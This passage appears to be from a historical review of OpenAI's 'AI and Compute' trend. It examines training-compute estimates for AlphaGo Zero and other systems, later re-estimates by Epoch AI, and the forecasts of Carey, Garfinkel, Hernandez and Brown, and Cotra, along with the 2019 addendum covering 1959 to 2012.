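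The same ratio explains the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures for AlphaZero, 420 and 1.3 petaflop/s-days. AlphaZero made 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, or 2.9 billion positions, which took as much compute as 8.6 billion forward passes. Dividing Epoch AI's 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP by that number gives 13 billion operations per pass, which is plausible for the period, when a pass through ResNet took 23 billion. OpenAI's figure is about 330 times Epoch AI's, not far from 270, so Epoch AI's figure almost certainly leaves out the compute used to play the games.

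The method of counting compute affects the line more than any other choice about the chart. If only the compute used to update the network is counted, AlphaZero used less than Xception and about 220 times as much as AlexNet. The doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaZero would then be 8.0 months instead of 3.8.

Including the compute used to play the games is reasonable. But part of the rise on the chart then comes from a change in how compute was used, from learning from data in 2012 to mostly producing data in the largest projects by 2017.

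*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, the team-playing successor to the Dota 1v1 bot. It gives the system's compute as 770 petaflop/s-days by the time it played the world champions in April 2019, but that covers only the work of updating the network, which was "a relatively small portion" of the total. AlphaGo Zero's figure of 1,860 doesn't measure the same thing, so comparing the two doesn't show which project was larger.

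### How much of AlphaGo Zero's compute was necessary

AlphaZero appeared in December 2017, seven weeks after AlphaGo Zero. Hernandez and Brown estimate that it reached AlphaGo Zero's level with 8 times less compute. They started from the 4.4-fold difference between the two complete training runs. AlphaZero also needed only 390,000 of its 700,000 updates to match AlphaGo Zero:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

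OpenAI gave the same figure in its 2020 summary of that work and put the interval at one year, presumably counting to AlphaZero's journal publication in 2018. If the estimate is right, DeepMind's first success, the highest point on the chart, used more compute than the result required. That is common with new capabilities, and it isn't an error, because OpenAI was trying to measure the compute used. But a repeat of the same achievement would have appeared much lower on the chart.

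The 8-fold saving may be too high, though. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaZero with the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and say they didn't try to reproduce the 40-day training of the larger version. The figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days seems to be for that longer training.

A rough count supports this. The three-day version played 4.9 million games, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024). *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an online estimate of the project's budget, assumes 211 moves per game. AlphaGo Zero ran about 1,600 forward passes per move, twice as many as AlphaZero. At 13 billion operations per pass, the games come to about 250 petaflop/s-days. The 40-day version played 29 million games with a network roughly twice as large, or about 2,900 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's margin of error, a factor of two to three, would easily explain the difference between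 2,900 and 1,860, but not between 250 and 1,860.

If that is right, the calculation combines the compute used by the 40-day program with the playing strength of the three-day one. AlphaZero had used about 230 petaflop/s-days when it caught up with the three-day version, only slightly less than the 250 that version seems to have needed. These numbers are too rough to rule out a reduction in compute, but they give little support for an eightfold one.

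### Later trends with and without the AlphaGo systems

Later analyses had to account for two very large Go programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Master was an improved version of the original AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, DeepMind tested Master in 60 online games against top professionals around New Year 2017, before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May. Master isn't among OpenAI's fifteen systems. Training it used about 22 times as much compute as training any earlier system, and training AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as Master. If OpenAI had included Master and ended the line there, the doubling time from AlexNet would have been just under three months.

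Sevilla and colleagues tested how Master and Zero affected the trend in record-setting models, meaning those that used more training compute than every model before them. They write that from 2016 to 2022 the record doubled about once a year with the two programs included, and at about the 2010–2015 rate without them. Their table shows a much smaller difference, with doubling times of 8.5 months with the programs and 7.5 months without. The table's growth rates, 0.4 and 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, match these doubling times, so the text is probably out of date or wrong. The table also has a misprint, since a median of 7.6 months lies outside its 95% interval of 6.1 to 7.1 months.

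The text and table do agree that including the two programs slows the trend. AlphaGo Zero came at the end of OpenAI's data and raised the end of the line. In the data for 2016 to 2022, both programs come near the beginning, so they raise the start of the line and make it less steep. AlphaGo Zero also remained the largest run until August 2021, so including it rules out several models that would otherwise have set records, and the number of points falls from nine to seven. With so few points, the estimate is very uncertain, and its interval runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

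Epoch AI repeated the test in 2024 with more data, this time on frontier models, which it defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero made almost no difference to the trend from 2010 to May 2024. A single line fitted to the whole period gives growth of 5.26 times a year with them and 5.30 without them, and a doubling time of 5.0 months either way. Both programs date from 2017, just past the middle of the period, so they can shift the line up or down but have little effect on its slope.

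The two Go programs make a difference when the fitted line is allowed to change slope. Without them, Epoch AI found that growth slowed to 4.2 times a year after 2018 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). With them, it slowed to 3.3 times a year (2.8 to 4.1). The doubling time is 5.8 months without them and 7.0 months with them. Over five years, the faster rate gives more than three times as much growth. Epoch AI says that the two programs "single-handedly warp the trend", making growth look faster before they appeared and slower afterwards.

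Epoch AI's tables also include a third type of fit, a line that can jump as well as change slope. It fits the data with the AlphaGo systems better than a line that only bends. Recent growth is then 4.35 times a year with the two programs and 4.82 without them, a much smaller gap. So the shape of the line matters about as much as the decision about the Go programs. Epoch AI warns that its growth rates and the date of the slowdown aren't robust, and it prefers the rounded figure of 4 times a year.

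### Whether a trend in the largest runs can leave them out

Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because it considered them not typical of modern machine learning. They played games, and most of their compute went to simulating those games to produce data. That is a fair reason to exclude them when forecasting language models, but a much weaker objection to OpenAI's claim, which was about compute "in the largest AI training runs". AlphaGo Zero was the largest known run, so it belongs in that trend despite its unusual purpose.

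Carey also read the trend as the size of the largest experiment at any given time. Sevilla and colleagues partly accept the argument. By default they exclude only models whose compute is more than two standard deviations below that of models from around the same time, because they want to study the ones pushing the limits. They say the most compute-intensive models arguably deserve the most attention. Their rule would keep AlphaGo Zero but very probably exclude DQN, which is more than three standard deviations below its neighbours on OpenAI's chart.

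Taken literally, OpenAI's claim covers only the systems that set a record for training compute when they appeared. Seven systems with usable values on OpenAI's chart did so: Dropout, AlexNet, *Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets*, VGG, DeepSpeech2, the translation system and AlphaGo Zero. A line fitted to those seven gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, the figure OpenAI published. Without the Go programs, the doubling time is 3.9 months. OpenAI's number is therefore a fair description of the record-holders in its sample for the period it covers, and the case against it as a description is weaker than its critics' focus on outliers suggests.

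This defence leaves very little evidence. The last two of the seven records account for most of the growth, from 0.30 petaflop/s-days in December 2015 to 1,860 less than two years later. One of them depends on OpenAI's guess about Google's data, and the other has no published arithmetic. Sevilla and colleagues similarly caution against regressions on record-setting models, because outliers tend to dominate them and the results reflect a few expensive projects more than any general pressure to use more compute. DeepMind's heavy spending on Go in 2017 belongs in a history of the largest runs, but it was poor evidence of what DeepMind or anyone else would spend on a different problem the next year.

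## 2018 to 2020: what forecasters inferred from the trend

OpenAI left open how long the growth could last. In July 2018, two months after the analysis appeared, Carey tried to estimate when the largest experiments would become unaffordable, and whether they would first pass the amount of computation that a human brain might need.

### When the money would run out

Carey used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, at which compute grows about 10.8-fold a year. Computation was also getting cheaper. Its price had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century and tenfold every 12 years more recently, a saving of 1.8-fold or 1.2-fold a year. Dividing the growth in compute by the fall in price gives the growth in cost, which is between 6-fold and 9-fold a year. In orders of magnitude per year:

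cost growth = 1/0.97 − 1/4 = 0.78, or 1/0.97 − 1/12 = 0.95

Here 0.97 is the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold. The cost of the largest run therefore grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey gave a range of 1.1 to 1.4 years because he used 0.97 in the formula instead of its inverse, 1.03, but the error barely changes his conclusions.

Carey's starting point was an estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. At Google's public price of $6.50 an hour for its chips, the final run would have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that, or about $3 million. Since OpenAI's trend concerns single runs, $3 million is arguably the better starting point, and using it would postpone every date below by about half a year.

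He then estimated the most that anyone could spend on one experiment. For a private company he used $20 billion, roughly the annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government he used 1% of GDP, or $200 billion. The Manhattan Project's three-year cost came to nearly 1% of GDP in 1945, and NASA spent about 0.5% a year at the height of the Apollo programme. He also considered new hardware that would make computation 1,000 times cheaper, beyond the usual fall in price.

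| Most that one experiment could cost | Years until the trend reaches it (Carey) | With the slip corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, private company | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| $200 billion, US government | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| $200 billion, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 | 7.7 to 9.3 |

Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Going much beyond a decade would require the whole economy to grow tenfold or more each year. He stressed that the trend could end sooner if AI research proved less profitable than investors hoped. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that growth would continue for five years on existing hardware. Carey called this "a bold prediction" because by then only a government could have afforded to keep the trend going.

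The price of computation is the least certain input. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series on forecasting, spending does not explain all the growth beyond Moore's law, because the move from ordinary processors to graphics chips also raised performance, and more specialised chips could raise it again. Even if the price fell tenfold every two years, twice as fast as in Carey's most favourable case, the trend would still reach $200 billion in about eight years.

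Companies have since reached spending on the scale Carey described, but later than his calculation required and spread over many uses. On his figures, a single run would have cost $20 billion by 2022 or early 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, triple its 2025 total, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital expenditure of the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025. So Carey didn't underestimate what companies would eventually be willing to pay. Growth in single runs slowed long before it reached his ceilings, which is consistent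 with their being upper bounds but made them a poor guide to when the slowdown would come.

### The brain-based milestones

Carey also asked how much computation the largest experiments might use before the trend ended. If it lasted 3.5 to 10 years, the largest experiment would use between 10^7 and 5 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. He compared this range with three amounts of computation that people had proposed as relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can.

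The first is the computation needed to simulate a human brain for an eighteen-year childhood. The median of the estimates Carey used was 10^18 operations per second, which corresponds to simulating the electrical behaviour of each neuron in some detail:

10^18 operations per second × 18 years ≈ 7 million petaflop/s-days

The second allows for AI systems learning more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after about 2.5 million games. A person would need nearly 300 years to play that many at an hour a game, so Carey replaced the eighteen years with 300. The third is the computation needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems, which means simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years.

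| Milestone | Petaflop/s-days | Years after AlphaGo Zero, on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood, lowest brain estimate | 200 | Already passed |
| Childhood, median estimate | 7 million | 3.4 |
| 300 years of Go, median estimate | 100 million | 4.6 |
| Childhood, highest estimate | 7 × 10^13 | 10.2 |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 | 18 to 27 |

Carey thought the trend could plausibly pass the median childhood and Go milestones before money ran out. He ruled out the evolution milestone, which would take many decades of Moore's law even after a rapid increase in spending.

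Carey stated that passing the childhood milestone would produce something like an eighteen-year-old's abilities only if the AI had a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data. These conditions matter a great deal. AlphaGo Zero used about nine times the 200 petaflop/s-days required by the lowest estimate of the milestone, but could only play Go. The brain estimates also differ by a factor of more than 10^11, which is about eleven years of growth even at OpenAI's rate, so the milestone is of very little use for predicting when AI will reach those abilities.

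Carey guessed that AGI would be easier than the evolution milestone implies, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm rather than leaving the computer to search for it. He was unsure whether AGI would come before or after the 300-year milestone. It might come after, because general intelligence should need more examples than Go does. But the original AlphaGo, which first studied human games, needed only about a tenth as many examples as AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing. AGI might also come sooner because simulating a brain may take far more computation than the brain's thinking does.

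He also offered a simpler check. If AGI seems further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet, then AGI should be more than six years away. This assumes that progress continues at the same pace, which the first half of his article gives a reason to doubt.

If the trend had continued, the largest training runs would have reached the median childhood milestone, about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, in early 2021. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. That is roughly a thirtieth of the milestone.

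### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Many readers took OpenAI's chart as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in February 2019, researcher Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion.

His argument starts from OpenAI's premise that compute is one of the main drivers of progress. Observers who learn that the progress they had already seen took much more compute than they had supposed should conclude that each unit of compute contributed less. Suppose someone had assumed that compute grew about tenfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, as it would have under the 18-month version of Moore's law. It actually grew by five and a half orders of magnitude, so by that person's reckoning each tenfold increase produced less than a fifth as much progress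 as they had believed.

Carey had shown that faster growth in compute is harder to sustain. The second half of the argument is therefore that progress should slow down fairly soon, and that the systems that exist when it does should be less impressive than people expect.

Garfinkel regarded this as the normal way to read such figures. The pharmaceutical industry worries when spending on drug research rises exponentially and the flow of new drugs stays the same. Economists are similarly gloomy about agriculture and chip manufacturing, where it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement. He wrote that anyone who wants to treat AI differently should give clear reasons.

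Garfinkel considered the argument that if some fixed amount of compute is nearly enough to produce human-level abilities, then faster growth in compute brings that threshold closer, however poor the returns have been so far. To support this argument, a forecaster has to estimate the threshold from independent evidence, show that compute will reach it before growth hits its limits, and show that this much compute would be nearly sufficient. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing at once. Even if someone did, he thought OpenAI's data would mostly change estimates of how soon "near-term" AGI would arrive if it was coming, for instance in five years instead of ten, and would do little to raise the probability of near-term AGI.

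Carey's milestones are the obvious candidates for a threshold, and their wide range supports Garfinkel's doubts about the first step. The threshold reply still matters because low returns in the past don't guarantee low returns later. A system might gain little from each increase in compute until it can do a whole job, and then become useful quickly.

Another possible reply is that observers may have misjudged the progress rather than the returns. If a system used far more compute than they expected, that could be a reason to think it more capable than it looks. This is somewhat plausible for systems whose abilities are hard to test, but not very plausible for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, whose results came from contests with clear scores.

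Garfinkel noted that OpenAI's data covers only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher, the trend gives relatively little support to either optimistic or pessimistic forecasts.

### *AI and Efficiency*: the same result for less compute

Neither Carey nor Garfinkel had a measurement of how fast algorithms were improving. Two years after the original analysis, Hernandez and Brown produced one, which OpenAI summarised in the post *AI and Efficiency*. They fixed a level of performance and measured how much compute a system needed to reach it, rather than tracking how well the best system performed each year, as was usual.

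They chose AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as the target. AlexNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of photographs. They then trained later image networks from scratch, mostly using public code and its recommended settings, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet.

AlexNet trained for 90 epochs in 2012. EfficientNet-b0, a Google network from 2019, matched its accuracy after 4 epochs, each with about half as many operations, so the total compute fell 44-fold. Across the best networks of the period, the compute needed to reach that accuracy halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same seven years.

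Different networks reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed one-eleventh as many epochs as AlexNet, but each epoch took 2.6 times as much computation, so the total fell by a factor of only 4.3. ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, reduced computation per epoch by a factor of 5.5 and the number of epochs by a factor of 4.5, so the total fell by a factor of about 25. Hernandez and Brown credited several general improvements, including networks with fewer connections, better ways of keeping signals in a steady range during training, and more suitable network sizes.

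The 44-fold figure is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and stopping its training there would have made the reduction 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how far each update moves the parameters, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Other choices lowered the estimate. They did almost no tuning of the newer networks for this modest accuracy target, and they ignored savings from lower numerical precision.

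They found similar or faster gains elsewhere:

| Original system | Later system | Task | Reduction in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | EfficientNet | Images, AlexNet level | 44 times | 16 months |
| ResNet | EfficientNet | Images, ResNet level | 10 times | 17 months |
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | Translation | 61 times | 6 months |
| Google's 2016 translation system | Transformer | Translation | 9 times | 4 months |
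| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8 times | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, trained again | Dota 2 | 5 times | 25 days |

The two image results are the most informative because they cover several years and many research groups, and they agree even though the second target is much harder. Each game result comes from a single group improving its own system over a short period, and the Go figure also has the version mismatch described earlier.

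Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the 300,000-fold rise in compute by the saving from ShuffleNet, the most efficient network by 2018:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

They called this product effective compute. It estimates how many more operations a team would have needed to match the 2018 results by scaling up 2012 systems, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas. OpenAI compared the adjustment to adjusting money for inflation, because an operation in 2019 accomplished more than one in 2012.

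Algorithms account for about a fifth of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Adding a 16-month doubling to a 3.4-month one shortens the doubling time only to 2.8 months. Algorithms matter more once growth in compute slows. Over the five years after Carey's article, halving the compute needed for the same result every 16 months would have let a fixed budget do about 13 times as much, even if chips had not improved at all.

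The product is more speculative than either factor, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledged, because it applies efficiency gains measured on a solved image problem to game-playing and language systems. They suspected that 25 was too low, because their method measures gains only after a result has been achieved and so misses those that made it possible in the first place. For example, enlarging the Atari program DQN until it could play Go might easily have taken 1,000 times the compute AlphaGo needed.

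The finding partly supports and partly weakens Garfinkel's argument. If algorithms account for some of the progress since 2012, compute accounts for less, and its returns were even lower than he supposed. But better algorithms aren't subject to Carey's spending limits, so progress need not slow as sharply as growth in compute does. Hernandez and Brown cautiously inferred a modest shift towards faster progress in the short term, and possibly a large one in the long term if the efficiency gains continued. They declined to forecast whether any of the trends would continue.

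### Combining the trends to 2030

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forecast posted on the web forum LessWrong in 2020, did extrapolate. Its starting point was that the 3.4-month trend could not last. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, the largest run would cost between $10 million and $100 million in 2021 and ten times more each year, reaching $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2025. The forecaster therefore replaced the trend with separate guesses about three sources of growth between 2020 and 2030:

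| Source of growth | Increase by 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 100 to 1,000 times | A 16-month halving time gives about 160 |
| Spending on a run | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Runs costing $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Hardware | 8 to 13 times | A slower Moore's law |
| Combined | 800,000 to 130 million times | Product of the three |

The spending estimate was based on what companies could afford and what they might earn. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $26 billion on research and development in 2019, and the world spent $43 billion a year on translation services, a market that language models might partly take over.

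Excluding algorithmic progress, the forecast implies that compute will grow between 8,000-fold and 130,000-fold in ten years, doubling every seven to nine months. That is less than half OpenAI's rate and slower than Epoch AI's 5.2-month doubling time for leading language models. The forecaster was right to abandon the 3.4-month trend but has so far underestimated growth.

However, the post also states that the old trend had held until 2020, on the grounds that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had reached the predicted range of thousands of petaflop/s-days. But AlphaGo Zero had already used 1,860 in 2017, and growth from there at OpenAI's rate would have reached about a million by the time GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. The post's cost estimate for GPT-3, $4.6 million, is also well below the trend, since Carey's calculation would have put the largest run of that date at more than $200 million.

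GPT-3 also fits poorly with the pessimistic reading. The largest runs had grown little in two and a half years, yet forecasters were not disappointed. A commenter on the post noted that the median prediction for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had dropped to 2033 after GPT-3. Another reader estimated that this was at least ten years earlier than before. These predictions show how people reacted to the results, but they don't measure progress itself.

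Other commenters criticized the algorithmic estimate. One argued that researchers had spent years tuning networks for ImageNet, and that reaching a known solution with less compute is much easier than solving a new problem, so the gains would not carry over. Another distinguished doing familiar things with less compute from exploring new things with less compute. This commenter thought only the second would bring AGI closer, and guessed that it made up about half of the improvement. The forecaster replied that the estimate covered only the first kind, and later added a note expressing less confidence in algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown's point about new capabilities counts against these criticisms, but nobody in the exchange had data on tasks that AI could not yet do.

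### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of the period, Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), made little use of the 3.4-month figure. Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, one with effects comparable to the industrial revolution's. She estimated the compute such a system would need from biological quantities, or "anchors", including the computation a brain does in a lifetime. At the time, she described her numbers as "very much in flux".

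Cotra estimated the compute available each year by multiplying spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, each with its own growth rate and upper limit. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she started from a cost of about $1 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, much as Carey had. She assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years.

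Cotra allowed for rapid growth at first, with spending on the most expensive run rising from $1 million in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2025. With computation also getting cheaper, that means about 4,000 times the compute, a doubling every five months. OpenAI's rate would have given about 205,000 times over the same period. After 2025, she assumed spending would double only every two years.

She also discounted the efficiency trend, assuming halving times of roughly two to three years instead of 16 months. Her reason was that ImageNet researchers could work directly on reducing the compute for a task they already knew how to do, which nobody can yet do for a transformative system. Her median estimate for when such a system would become affordable was about 2050.

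Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later comparison with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, which found that Cotra had underestimated yearly growth in effective compute. Her near-term doubling time for raw compute was close to the actual one, so her low estimate of algorithmic progress probably explains a good part of the error.

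## November 2019: the addendum on systems from 1959 to 2012

OpenAI's 2018 chart began in 2012, so it could not show whether rapid growth in training compute was new. In November 2019, OpenAI published an addendum at the end of the original analysis with data going back to 1959. Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote it.

The addendum divides the history of AI training into two eras. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months.

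### The older systems

Sevilla and colleagues write that the addendum added ten papers, but OpenAI's chart labels eleven systems from before the 2018 sample. They may have miscounted, or two of the labeled systems may come from one paper. OpenAI did not publish its totals or calculations for these systems, so the table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the four that can be matched to Epoch's list.

| System | Date | What it learned to do | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) |
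|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1959 | Sort simple patterns | 6.9 × 10^5 (1957 version); 7.2 × 10^8 (1960 version) |
| NETtalk | 1987 | Pronounce written English | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| ALVINN | 1988 | Steer a vehicle along a road | |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1990s | Play backgammon | 1.8 × 10^13 (1992 version) |
| Recurrent network for speech | 1990s | Process speech | |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | Read handwritten characters | 2.8 × 10^12 |
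| Bidirectional LSTM for speech | 2005 | Identify speech sounds | |
| Deep belief nets | 2006 | Recognise digits | |
| Evolving LSTMs | Late 2000s | Process sequences | |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST record | 2010 | Read handwritten digits | |
| Human performance on MNIST and NORB | 2012 | Recognise digits and toy objects | |

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. An LSTM is a recurrent network with memory cells that help it keep information for longer. A bidirectional LSTM reads the sequence in both directions. Deep belief nets made it easier to train networks with many layers by training one layer at a time. MNIST and NORB are standard collections of test images.

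The chart has no system between the perceptron and NETtalk, a gap of 28 years. The other ten systems all fall in the last 25 years of the period.

### How good the estimates are

OpenAI used the same methods as in 2018. Where possible, it rebuilt the old models in modern software and used a program to count the operations. But many old papers left out details of their computational setup. Estimating compute from the hardware was also harder than for recent systems, because early computers differed so much in design that no single utilisation rate could apply to them all.

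OpenAI therefore aimed only for the right order of magnitude for the older systems, whereas it aimed to be within a factor of two to three for the systems after 2012. It also published a version of the chart with error bars and another that separated the systems into speech, language, vision, games and fundamental research.

Errors of this size have little effect on the estimated doubling time because the period is so long. At one doubling every two years, compute grows about 100-million-fold between 1959 and AlexNet in 2012. The perceptron has by far the most influence on the slope because it is so far from the other points. Even so, if a line fitted to the eleven systems gave a doubling time of 24 months, a tenfold error in the perceptron estimate would change that only to about 22 or 27 months.

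The perceptron estimate could be wrong by more than that, though. Epoch AI's figures for the 1957 and 1960 versions differ by a factor of about 1,000. The lowest label on OpenAI's vertical axis is 10^-14 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^5 FLOP, which suggests OpenAI's value was close to the smaller figure. Raising the estimate by a factor of 1,000 would lengthen the doubling time from 24 months to about 35.

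### The modern half of the chart

The addendum describes its second era as running "from 2012 to now", but the modern half of the chart has the same fifteen systems as in 2018, the latest being AlphaZero, from December 2017. Hao (2019), reporting on the addendum for *MIT Technology Review*, noted that the chart left out the language models BERT and GPT-2 and the StarCraft program AlphaStar.

The addendum was a missed opportunity to test the trend. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run in November 2019 would have used over 150 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, but the addendum included no system that could confirm or contradict this. Repeating the 3.4-month figure beside new data covering half a century made it look better established, although the evidence for it had not changed.

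### Where the break falls

The two lines meet around AlexNet because OpenAI's two samples meet there. OpenAI did not report testing other dates for the change in growth. If growth had sped up a few years earlier, the chart would have looked much the same, with a few points from the faster period at the end of the first line.

Sevilla and colleagues tested another start date for the new era, and it made little difference. They estimated a doubling time before the break of 21.3 months using 19 systems up to 2009, and 19.6 months using 26 systems up to 2011 (95% interval 15.6 to 25.0). The doubling time after the break was also nearly the same whether the new era began in 2010 or 2012.

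They prefer 2010 for historical reasons. Researchers had trained image networks on graphics chips since at least 2006, and in 2009 a Stanford group used them for a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet's 60 million. Between 2009 and early 2012, leading speech-recognition groups also came to expect major advances from deep learning. The addendum's last two systems are consistent with the 2010 date. Dan Cireşan and colleagues built both, with up to nine hidden layers compared with AlexNet's eight, yet the addendum puts them in the first era.

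AlexNet is still a reasonable landmark because of its influence, but the chart is not evidence that compute growth changed speed in 2012 in particular.

### How the older half has held up

OpenAI's estimated doubling time of about two years agrees well with Sevilla and colleagues' 21.3 months. Their ten record-setting systems from 1952 to 2009 gave a doubling time of 19.9 months (14.4 to 30.4). They expect that a larger sample would lengthen their estimate slightly, bringing it closer to OpenAI's, because small experiments from recent years are easier to find than old ones.

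The agreement is not fully independent, because Sevilla and colleagues followed OpenAI's methods for estimating compute and cite the papers behind several of the same systems. Even so, later work agrees less closely with the newer half of the chart. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months rather than every 3.4.

Long-run averages are easier to get right than short ones, however, and this one hides a large change in speed. Epoch AI's list has compute estimates for 60 systems from 1959 to 2009, including 12 from the gap between the perceptron and NETtalk. Fitting lines to them gives these results:

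| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 to 2009 | 60 | 21 months |
| 1959 to 1986 | 13 | 6 years |
| 1987 to 2009 | 47 | 15 months |

The trend line for the whole period nearly matches Sevilla and colleagues', but neither part of the period grew at that rate. The early systems vary so much that their 90% interval runs from a doubling time of about two and a half years to no growth. For the later systems, the interval is 12 to 20 months. Splitting the data at NETtalk, where there is a visible jump, somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two parts.

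The largest systems show the change more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that training the 1960 perceptron took 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP. No later system it has an estimate for exceeded that until NETtalk in 1987, at 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP. That is a 39-fold rise in 27 years, whereas doubling every two years would have produced about a 12,000-fold rise. The estimates are rough, and some systems without estimates may have used more compute, but only a very large error would make these figures consistent with steady two-year doubling.

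### Whether AI winters show in the data

AI has gone through periods of high investment followed by "AI winters", when funding and interest fell sharply. OpenAI wrote that it did not see these booms and busts in the compute used by learning systems, and that they seemed to have had only a small effect on it.

The chart has no systems from the 1960s, 1970s or early 1980s, so it can't support this claim for those years. A straight line across the gap looks the same whether compute grew steadily or stayed flat for 20 years and then jumped.

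The addendum also excludes expert systems, programs that apply handwritten rules based on specialists' knowledge. OpenAI says in a footnote that these attracted substantial investment during the first era. The exclusion fits the subject, since a program that doesn't learn has no training compute. It also means that a rise and fall in spending on expert systems could affect the chart only indirectly, by changing how much money was left for learning systems.

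For the history of computing in AI, OpenAI refers readers to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1998). Moravec gives a very different account, in which general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990 while the power available to AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second.

In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) attributes this to money. In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the world's largest computers. In the 1960s they used medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars. Military funding fell sharply around 1970, and researchers spent most of the next decade on ageing PDP-10 computers. In the 1980s many groups bought $100,000 Vax machines and then $10,000 workstations, which were no faster. Computers became much cheaper, but AI researchers got more machines rather than faster ones, and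 this "dilution", as Moravec calls it, absorbed the gains in efficiency. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year.

Moravec measures the speed of computers, whereas training compute also depends on how long a run lasts. The economist Hanson (1998) also objected, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, that Moravec compares the supercomputers of AI's pioneers in 1960 with typical workstations in 1990. Headline results may have come from better machines than the typical researcher had. This was true of computer chess because, as Moravec notes, computer companies lent their best machines to it. But chess programs such as Deep Blue relied mainly on search and hand-tuned rules, so they would not appear in a chart of training compute.

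Epoch AI's estimates, which count operations rather than computer speed, also show little growth before the late 1980s, so Moravec was probably broadly right about learning systems. OpenAI may still be right in the narrow sense that compute did not visibly rise in the booms and fall in the busts, since it seems to have stayed low through both. But funding could still have had a large effect, and this pattern does not fit the description of a first era that roughly tracked Moore's law throughout.

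### Hedges and recommendations

OpenAI said it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion from the data alone, but thought the trend probably reflected both limits on how much compute researchers could use for these results and their willingness to pay for larger experiments. This explanation fits Moravec's history better than the claim about AI winters does, since he thought willingness to pay had been missing.

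OpenAI called itself "very uncertain" about the future but kept to its 2018 view that the rapid growth could well continue. It did not say in the addendum what evidence would count against the trend.

OpenAI mainly recommended that policymakers consider giving more money to academic AI research, because some kinds of research were becoming more expensive. It had argued for this in testimony to Congress earlier that year. In a response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it had also proposed dedicated computing clusters where universities and companies could work together to measure AI systems and assess their safety.

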